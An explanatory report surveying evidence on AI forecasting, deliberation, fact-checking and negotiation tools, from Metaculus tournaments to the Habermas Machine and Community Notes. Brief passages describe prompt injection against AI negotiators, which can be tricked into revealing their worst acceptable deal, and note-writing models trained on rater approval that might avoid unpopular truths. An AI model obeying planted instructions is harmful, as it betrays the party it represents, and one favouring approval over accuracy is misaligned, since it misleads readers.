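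Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price. Each does appear to beat it when tested alone, and Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because other people had already singled out those two. Both the system and the superforecasters had the market prices, so access to them isn't a reason to think the comparison favours AI. But it does mean that much of the accuracy on both sides came from the market.

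The benchmark's simplest models did much better when given the market price. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 71. These models had no search tools, so specialised systems should do much better than they did without a price. But an official with an unusual question won't have a market price to start from, so ForecastBench's market results may overstate how well the tools would work for that official.

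### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a more recent comparison. Each season it gives the same questions to bots and to a team of ten "Pros", chosen for their excellent forecasting records. The Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts, so the comparison also addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone.

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, combined their forecasts into a team, and compared the two teams on the 99. For a yes/no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

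100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 50 per cent to an event that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41 per cent, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 49.4 per cent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
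|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear progress over the first four seasons, then nearly caught up. The 95 per cent interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37 and doesn't overlap with the one for the second quarter of 2025, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) considers the further change over the summer too small to be meaningful.

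In spring, the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes/no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, although Metaculus warns that these groups are small. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, a stronger result than the team comparison suggests, but Wilson reports that only four did by summer.

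In summer, a team of the ten best bots did better against the Pros than a team of all 274, scoring −0.26 compared with −12.08. Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters are good and make different mistakes, but adding weak forecasters eventually makes the result worse.

On 5 September 2026, a bot became the first AI to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to both humans and bots. Other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent about $2,000 on computing power and data. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

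The win is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also gives more points for being close to the right answer for longer, so a bot that answers every question and updates constantly has an advantage over people with less time. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, shows how much this can affect rankings. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 37th out of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, but it also came 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

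Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting startup Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He argues that human forecasters often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

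Cost may matter as much as accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas FutureSearch, another startup, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At that price, an organisation could afford forecasts for hundreds of decisions, including many for which it would never have hired a forecaster.

### What has driven the improvement

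Better general models account for much of the progress. Over the first four Metaculus tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots that used the newest models ranked near the top. The surrounding software became important only in autumn 2025, when most builders were already using the best models. The top five bots then beat a plain version of the same kind of model by 5 to 11 points per question. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that plain models gain about 0.9 points a month, so good software added about as much as nine months of model progress.

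Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. This is one of the few measurements of how far ahead a deliberate effort can get. It fits the expectation that such efforts will speed up tools by months, but it measures a lead in accuracy, not how much earlier anyone used a forecast.

Builders know much less about which techniques produce the lead. Among the prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, those that calculated base rates rigorously or capped their most extreme probabilities did better. Neither technique was clearly related to scores in spring 2026. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026) tested 33 features of that season's bots, and none was significantly related to scores after correcting for the number of tests. The analysis included only about 42 bots, so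 it could easily have missed a useful technique.

AI forecasting tools might also improve through practice on large numbers of questions. People write good forecasting questions slowly, and a question about next year can't be scored until then. Software can generate thousands of short-term questions from news or data series, then look up the results. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden singled out this kind of question generation as a project likely to have lasting value. Developers can use the questions to test a model and also to train it, by adjusting it according to the accuracy of its forecasts.

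Some developers have trained models on questions with known answers. Foresight-32B, a fairly small model, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.179 on Metaculus questions that its developers had kept out of its training, compared with 0.211 for a much larger general model. Mantic, a British startup, used similar training to raise an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a different scale, where higher is better. *AI Forecasting in 2026* rates the evidence for such training as moderate, because some of the results come from private tests on past events.

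Automatically generated questions are biased toward those that can be answered from a database, because these are the easiest for software to write. Training on them may therefore improve forecasts of exchange rates more than forecasts of how a government will react to a crisis.

### Testing on past events

Developers also test their systems on events that have already happened, which they call backtesting or pastcasting. They take a model whose training data ends in, say, March, ask it about something that happened in June, and let it search only for documents published before the question opened. They can change the instructions and repeat the test on the same questions as often as they like, which wouldn't work with human forecasters because they can't forget what happened.

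The test is useful only if the model has no access to the outcome, but information from after the event can reach the model in several ways. A developer may be wrong about when the model's training data ends. A search engine may give the wrong date for an article, or a page may have an old date but contain later edits. Even a sentence that mentions "the former minister" could reveal the answer to a question about a resignation.

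Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes and found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores.

Leaks of this kind have undermined earlier claims that AI had caught up with people. Phan and colleagues, for example, reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But they had applied Platt scaling only to the system's forecasts, and without it the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Halawi couldn't reproduce the result on other questions, and later critics thought the system's searches had probably returned information from after the events.

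AIA Forecaster, a more carefully tested system, scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results. They also tested it on 64 live market questions, too few to show whether it was better or worse than the market. In May 2026, *AI Forecasting in 2026* concluded that no claim of parity with superforecasters had been tested rigorously enough. Results from live questions changed that assessment later that year.

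Backtesting is still useful for development when the cut-off is strict, and several systems that developers improved this way later did well in live tournaments. It would be more useful with models trained only on old documents, because developers could ask them about events years after their training data ended. This might eventually help test longer-range forecasts, although the models would have to be capable enough for the results to apply to modern systems.

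### Scenarios and public-source analysis

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, but people making plans often want to know how events might unfold and what could change them. Forethought describes an automated version of scenario planning, which organisations now do in expensive workshops. A user describes a situation and a possible intervention. The system identifies the main people and organisations involved, and language models play their roles. Another model determines what happens as a result of their choices. After hundreds of runs, the system reports the most common outcomes and the moments where the runs diverged.

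Current models can already do a basic version of this, but it's hard to tell whether the results are good. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and even then they will see only one of the many paths the system described. If the system gave that path a 5 per cent chance, it may have been wrong, or something unlikely may have happened. A forecaster can settle this doubt by answering thousands of short questions, but nobody can do the same with long, detailed scenarios about the next decade.

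Running the simulation hundreds of times doesn't correct a fault that every run shares. A game master that underestimates how often governments break their promises will do so in every run, and the consistent results may look reassuring. Developers could test the tools on historical scenarios, compare near-term parts of the results with good forecasts, or ask experts whether the results are realistic, but none of these checks fully distinguishes an accurate model of the world from a plausible story. Scenario tools might still be useful for drawing people's attention to possibilities they hadn't considered, even if the probabilities are wrong.

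Automated open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public information, is meant to explain the present rather than predict the future. In Forethought's sketch, a reader selects a claim in a news story, and the system uses a database of organisations and people to report who benefits from the claim and what might explain it. For example, it might offer three explanations for a company's announcement, with the evidence for each.

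Forecasting systems already do some of this when they gather evidence, so tournaments test it indirectly. But tournaments don't test whether a system has correctly identified someone's motives, and often there's no public answer to check against. The most important facts may also be private, and people who expect automated analysis have more reason to be selective about what they reveal. A system that states a guess about motives too confidently could mislead everyone who relies on it.

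### What the tests don't cover

The results so far come from questions that resolve within about a year, often much sooner. All the questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament resolved between January and May, and the Cup lasts four months. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them properly over several years.

Most of the questions also ask what will happen, rather than what would happen if someone made a particular choice. Questions of the second kind, called conditional questions, are more useful for policy. About a year before its experts spoke to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

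Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose growing danger from AI leads to both more accidents and more safety laws. A system might then correctly predict more accidents if a law passes, even though the law itself reduces them. To study whether AI can distinguish the effects of a decision from things that tend to happen alongside it, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the effect.

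Forecasts of AI progress have been particularly poor. Astral Codex Ten argues that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Forecasters usually start from historical base rates, which may fail when the technology is changing so quickly. But some experts think the forecasters made one large mistake that affected their answers to many related questions, rather than showing a lasting weakness. Either way, a system's good record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence that it would give timely warning of dangerous AI.

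None of the benchmarks or tournaments measured whether anyone made a better decision. The nearest result in *AI Forecasting in 2026* is from an experiment in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made 991 people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. The experiment does not show that people act on these better forecasts.

Traders do act on AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers, and that one of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on a prediction market in seven months. Stories like this are weak evidence, because people who lose money are less likely to make the news. Trading is also an unusually easy case, since anyone who trusts a forecast more than the market's price knows what to buy. Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American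 company with scenarios for future regulation. In that kind of work, it's much less obvious what to do with a forecast and much harder to tell afterwards whether it helped.

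## How good are AI tools for deliberation, fact-checking and negotiation now?

AI fact-checking is in daily use on X, where AI systems write about half of the corrections that readers see. AI tools for deliberation have done well in controlled experiments, and a London council has begun to try them with its residents. AI negotiators mostly bargain with one another in simulations, although some large companies also use them.

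These tools are harder to grade than forecasting systems. Researchers can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but they can't look up whether a town should close a street to cars. They therefore usually measure whether people approve of what a tool produces. Approval matters if the tool is meant to bring people together, but people can approve of something that is wrong.

### The Habermas Machine

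The most careful experiments on AI tools for deliberation tested the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to write statements that a divided group can endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their street. Each privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. The process then has five steps:

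1. A language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32, which combine the neighbours' opinions in different ways.
2. Another model predicts how each neighbour would rank the drafts, using what that person wrote.
3. Software combines the predicted rankings as if the neighbours had voted in a ranked-choice election, and sends them the most successful drafts.
4. The neighbours rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
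5. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the neighbours vote again.

This takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule prevents several near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It also uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting strength of preference could reward participants who exaggerate. It also reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed.

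### Results from 5,734 people

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK. They compared it with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were about 20 per cent longer, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

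This is a fairly modest win, since the human mediators were amateurs and had no round of criticism in which to improve their drafts. The researchers put more weight on speed and scale, because the AI wrote each statement in seconds while people needed several minutes.

The criticisms improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. To test whether people just liked a statement more after working on it, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but some of the new statements ignored them. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

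People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the majority side minus the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

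Reading other people's opinions wasn't enough to increase agreement. In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated one another's paragraphs without a mediator, and agreement stayed the same. But the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Good mediation may therefore be what changes minds, whether a person or an AI does it. If so, AI's contribution is to make mediation less expensive.

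The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, apparently produced agreement without siding with the majority. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. On five, there was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that real assemblies usually include, and no public body had to respond to its conclusions.

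The researchers trained the Habermas Machine on top of Chinchilla, a fairly small language model. They found evidence that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had received only instructions. This suggests that specialised work on a tool can be worthwhile even when a better general model is available, although general models have improved a great deal since 2024.

### Is agreement the right goal?

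Several critics object to the aim rather than the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, in which people should be free to reason their way to any conclusion. Volpe says Habermas never claimed that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

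Tessler and colleagues' 2024 paper partly answers Volpe. A group statement can describe a disagreement, and people who hold different views may still endorse it as a fair account of where the group stands. Their later paper treats the voting rule as something people can inspect and change, for example to give minorities more weight. This answers Palomo Hernández well on the voting rule but less convincingly on the language models, because nobody can inspect their choice of words in the same way.

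The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts. If all five neighbours wrongly believe that closing the street would delay ambulances, their agreed statement may repeat the mistake. A company's board could similarly agree on a false belief about the safety of its next AI model. Deliberation tools would therefore work best alongside tools that check whether participants' beliefs are true.

### From five people to a whole town

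The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of about five people. In theory, a newer language model could read a thousand opinions at once, but participants' time would still limit the process. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI reduces the mediator's work but not that of the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

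There is some evidence that such representatives would agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI agents to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed a well-known logic puzzle. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points with ordinary chat models and 44 with reasoning models.

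About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gaps were almost the same when the comparison matched levels of participation. Consensus among the agents didn't indicate that they had found the right answer. Political questions differ from logic puzzles, and Shao's agents had only an initial answer to represent, not a person's wider values. Even so, a council that consulted simulated residents might conclude that its real residents agreed when they didn't.

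Trials of AI deliberation tools with residents have started. Demos, a British think tank, is running a €1 million project called Waves with two English councils. In its first phase, over 1,200 people in Camden answered a question about adult social care, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. This shows that a council can recruit many people, but not that AI helped them deliberate well or that the council made a better decision.

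*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. The public may have doubts about it too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the favourable British results with a less encouraging survey that asked 1,850 people in Germany how useful AI would be for various deliberation tasks. The survey didn't test actual AI output, so people might feel differently after using a good system, but a council would first have to persuade them to try it.

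### How Community Notes chooses what to display

Volunteers on Community Notes write short, sourced corrections and rate one another's. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The software infers a position for each rater from past ratings alone, and these positions closely match political leanings.

In simplified form, the software fits this equation to the ratings:

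expected rating = a + g + h + (p × s)

Here, a is the average rating across all notes, g is how generous the rater usually is, p is the rater's position and s is the note's slant. The remaining term, h, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures the support that the note's slant can't explain. X displays the note if h is high enough.

Suppose twelve people rate two notes. Eight lean left (p = −1) and four lean right (p = +1). A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and we ignore a and g for simplicity.

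| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Total | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.69 |

The score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, regardless of how many raters each side has, so Note B scores higher, whereas a simple vote would rate the notes equally. If the threshold were 0.6, X would display only Note B. The real system also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings and holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side.

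None of this needs a language model, because the rule is a statistical method and volunteers wrote and rated every note when Twitter began testing the programme in January 2021. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems. Developers can apply the rule elsewhere without waiting for better AI, but they need many people with different views who are willing to give ratings.

### AI note-writers

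*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement and admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must pass automated quality checks on 50 notes before it can publish. Its daily limit then depends on how people rate its notes. It can submit 50 a day if its notes rated helpful outnumber those rated unhelpful by 10 per cent of its total, and 500 a day if the margin reaches 20 per cent.

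The largest AI writer of Community Notes is X's own Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The system first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two language models then research the post and write up to three drafts each, and other models reject drafts that look unnecessary, badly sourced or unlikely to succeed. Once raters can see a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems bound to fail.

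Studies of how well AI notes perform seem at first to contradict each other. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed all 423,915 notes from a seven-month period, of which AI wrote 7.4 per cent. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| Analysis | Period | AI notes that X displayed | Human notes that X displayed |
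|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Both comparisons are unfair, R Street's to people and Li and Bakker's to the AI. AI writers can only write about posts that users have flagged, which are more likely to need a note, while people can write about any post. This inflates the AI's advantage in R Street's figures. Li and Bakker avoided most of this problem by comparing notes on the same posts, but their AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, and people had often written a note by then. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the scoring system penalises notes with few ratings.

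When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18. In another analysis, they compared the ratings that the same person gave to an AI note and a human note on one post. The ratings were equal 71 per cent of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8 per cent of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2 per cent of the time. By the raters' standards, the AI notes were therefore only slightly better than the human ones.

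The advantage also depended on the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This matters because a note needs support from both sides.

AI note writers tend to correct posts that don't need correcting. In R Street's data, raters who marked an AI note as unhelpful gave this reason about half the time, more often than for human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

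### Acceptance and accuracy

By June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52 per cent of the notes X displayed, according to Miller and colleagues. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people. The daily number of helpful notes, from people and AI combined, was 86 per cent higher in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. This suggests AI has added corrections rather than just replacing human ones, although other changes could have contributed to the increase. Miller and his co-authors work on Community Notes, so this isn't an independent evaluation.

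These figures measure acceptance rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study appeared in 2024, before X allowed AI writers. One of the Community Writer's models has since been trained on which notes people found helpful, and other models filter its drafts by how likely they are to succeed. This should make the notes clearer and less partisan, but it could also teach the system to avoid true statements that raters dislike, which acceptance rates wouldn't reveal.

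A few operators now have a lot of influence over what readers see. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. An earlier analysis in Columbia Journalism Review had put the share of eight AI accounts at 5 to 10 per cent. R Street warns that a few high-volume operators could introduce a consistent slant. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, replied to Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes, citing their growing number. Human raters limit what a biased operator could publish, but they can rate only the corrections that someone proposes.

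The raters' time is also scarce. More than 70 per cent of AI notes and almost 80 per cent of human notes in R Street's data were still waiting for enough ratings, or enough support from both sides. R Street estimates that if volunteers rated all the neglected AI notes, the number of AI notes displayed would roughly double. As with the Habermas Machine, writing has become so easy that the main limit is now human attention.

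### Late notes and divisive claims

Notes work fairly well once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after X attached a note. But notes often miss the early stage when a post spreads fastest, according to a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts covered in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). In R Street's data, AI-written notes that reached a verdict took a median of 6.0 hours to do so, compared with 6.3 for human-written ones, so AI writing had not shortened this part of the delay much.

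The rule also works badly where people disagree most. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found no notes on 93.1 per cent of the false claims it checked about the 2026 US midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the builder of an AI note-writer describes a false story about a candidate that attracted more than a hundred proposed notes, only about 2 per cent of which had reached helpful status when she checked. She also cites an analysis of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries, which concluded that the rule's design causes the trouble with polarising subjects.

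AI writers may reduce this problem a little. R Street found that X displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes on political subjects, compared with 5.7 per cent of human ones. But the limits on submissions tend to make it worse. The midterms bot needed more successful notes to keep its allowance, so it started writing about less controversial subjects, such as the causes of body odour.

A fact-checker that shows no correction when people disagree would be least useful in the most important arguments. If views on the dangers of AI became partisan, it might well show few corrections about them, however good the evidence was. The advantage of this rule is that people who distrust experts may accept the corrections that do appear. A company's board or a government department needs that compromise less, because it can ask an AI fact-checker for a direct answer and check the sources itself.

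### What AI negotiators are supposed to find

Negotiators can often do better than splitting every difference. Suppose a buyer and a supplier are arguing about when to deliver some goods and when to pay for them. The numbers show how much each side would gain from getting its way completely:

| | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 10 points for early delivery | 4 points for late delivery |
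| Payment date | 4 points for late payment | 10 points for early payment |

If they compromise halfway on both dates, each gets 7 points. If they agree on early delivery and early payment, each gets 10. The extra 6 points between them are a joint gain, which they get because each gives way on the date that matters less to them.

Neither side in a negotiation wants to reveal its priorities. A buyer who admits to being desperate for early delivery, for example, may have to pay more for it. A mediator that both sides trust could hear their priorities in private and propose a better deal. Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation combines such a mediator with an AI negotiator for each party.

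### Experiments with AI negotiators

Researchers can test AI negotiators on a scale that would be impossible with people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for language-model agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios. The organisers were inspired by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited experts to submit strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. They argue that established theories of human negotiation are well suited to improving AI negotiators. They also note that large multinational companies have begun to use automated negotiators, and that AI agents have negotiated legal contracts with each other.

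An AI negotiator that does well one to one may fail when it has rivals. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compared nine designs, from simple rules to agents that had learned from experience, in a simulated market tournament. Agents on the same side competed for scarce demand, as sellers do when there are few buyers. One agent that had practised only in isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once it faced competition. A version that had practised against rivals avoided this problem but failed because some of the numbers it received during the tournament didn't match those it had seen in training. More sophisticated designs didn't reliably do better. The researchers also extended the tournament to nine agents that ran on language models.

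One-to-one trials can miss failures like these, neither of which would have appeared in one. The failures are especially relevant to AI companies, which would rarely negotiate in isolation. Two companies might be discussing a joint pause in training while a third tries to recruit their staff and customers.

Language-model negotiators are also vulnerable to manipulation because they have to read what the other side writes. An opponent can try to plant instructions in a message or talk the agent into revealing the worst deal it would accept. If many people used the same model, one successful trick could work in thousands of negotiations.

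The Habermas Machine is some evidence that AI can mediate between people, and Tessler and colleagues suggest contract negotiation and conflict resolution as later uses. But their participants only had to endorse a paragraph, and endorsing a statement in favour of higher wages is much easier than signing a contract to pay them.

### Companies and states

Serious bargaining between AI companies or governments would differ from the simulations. Experimenters can give each agent its goals and score the deal against them, but a government's departments may disagree about what the country wants. Researchers can also run a simulation thousands of times because a failure does almost no harm, whereas there are too few treaties to test an AI negotiator that way. The parties may also refuse to trust the same mediator, particularly if one of them built it.

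Simulated negotiations usually don't include the risk that one side will break its promise. Two rival AI companies would face that risk, so they might need something like the AI arms inspectors that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest, which would check compliance without leaking secrets.

AI inspection of this kind is still a design sketch. Before anyone could rely on it, both companies would have to agree on what the system may inspect, make sure nobody had hidden a data centre from it, and check that the other side hadn't tampered with it. Better language models would help with reading the records but wouldn't solve the other problems by themselves.

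A more realistic early use of AI in negotiation is to search for options that human negotiators then approve or reject. Checking a proposal is much easier than finding one, and if the system missed a good deal, the negotiators would be no worse off than without it.

### Use outside the laboratory

Fact-checking is by far the most mature of these uses of AI, and negotiation is probably the least, at least for anything as important as an agreement on AI safety.

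| Kind of tool | Best evidence so far | Use outside the laboratory | Main thing nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Controlled experiments with thousands of people in the UK | Early public consultations | That institutions make better decisions |
| Fact-checking | Millions of ratings on a live platform | Daily use on X since September 2025 | That AI notes are accurate as well as popular |
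| Negotiation | Large simulations in which AI agents bargain with each other | Some commercial use | That AI can help rivals reach high-stakes agreements |
| Monitoring of agreements | Design sketches | None in the examples described here | That rivals would trust it with their secrets |

The order has a lot to do with what each tool needs from other people. X already had volunteers, a rule for judging their notes and a platform to display them on, so outside developers only had to supply AI-written notes. They also got feedback within hours and could see which notes had failed. A deliberation tool needs a council or parliament willing to act on the results, and its designers may wait years to learn whether the decision was good. A negotiation tool needs at least two parties to adopt it at the same time, and a monitoring system needs them to give it access to things they would normally hide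 from each other.

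## Would the tools be built and used in time without special effort?

Companies would probably build many of these tools eventually, even if no philanthropist paid for them. What matters is the date. It depends on how long developers take to build a tool once it becomes possible, and on how long the people whose decisions matter then take to start using it:

date of use = date the tool becomes possible + building lag + adoption lag

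Suppose, with invented figures, that a company starts selling a tool for negotiators 6 months after it becomes possible to build, and a foreign ministry takes another 24 months to start using it. A funder could get the tool into use 3 months sooner by halving the first delay, or 6 months sooner by cutting the second by a quarter.

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Qureshi gives COVID-19 vaccines as an example of a long lag. Researchers had proven the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example can also support the opposite view, because developers needed less than a year once the danger was obvious. If AI gives the world a clear warning and then a year to respond, companies might supply protective tools in time by themselves, but a sudden intelligence explosion might not leave them that long.

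### Why the market might make the effort pointless

AI companies are racing to build models that reason well about complex problems, and other companies have growing incentives to turn those models into products. Someone who wants to do good could therefore work on something else and wait for the tools. Qureshi accepts this objection "to some extent".

General chatbots strengthen the case that the tools would be built and used without special effort. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models often replace search engines, and that people use them for both personal and highly specialised advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about the chance of a dock strike is already using an epistemic tool, even though nobody designed it for forecasting. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, so at least one large AI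 company has researchers thinking about when such advice deserves trust.

In their appendices for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe three ways an effort to speed up a tool could be swamped. The simplest is that companies have already taken the best opportunities. Hedge funds pay for forecasts of oil prices, so a philanthropist who funds one more oil forecaster adds very little.

Philanthropic money may also displace commercial money. Suppose a foundation gives £2 million to a team building an AI mediator, and a company that was about to spend £1.5 million on a similar product drops its plans. Total investment rises by only £500,000. Any early lead also tends to shrink unless the foundation keeps paying, because companies invest less in the tool until it is no more advanced than it would have been without the grant.

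Finally, automation may make today's work much faster to repeat. A team might spend two years assembling a database of past negotiations, and three years later an AI system might do the same job in an afternoon. The team's work would have made the database available sooner, but it would have no further value once the AI system had built its own.

A different problem is the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a task. The appendices mention automated translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of tools obsolete. Today's forecasting systems often follow steps that a developer wrote, such as finding a base rate before searching for news. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects future systems to move between different kinds of evidence without following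 a fixed series of steps. They would still use base rates, without being told when to.

In the Metaculus tournaments, good software gave the best bots a lead equal to about nine months of model progress. Hand-built knowledge did help, but a lead of that size soon disappears unless the developers keep improving their software.

### Gaps and delays

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest in the Forethought appendices that commercial investors might take a year or two to compensate for a philanthropic push. A delay that short would hardly matter for most technologies, but it could cover much of the critical period if AI is improving fast. They also argue in their main Forethought paper that money and talent are pouring into AI because there are more good opportunities than people have taken up. If so, it should be possible to speed up almost any application somewhat.

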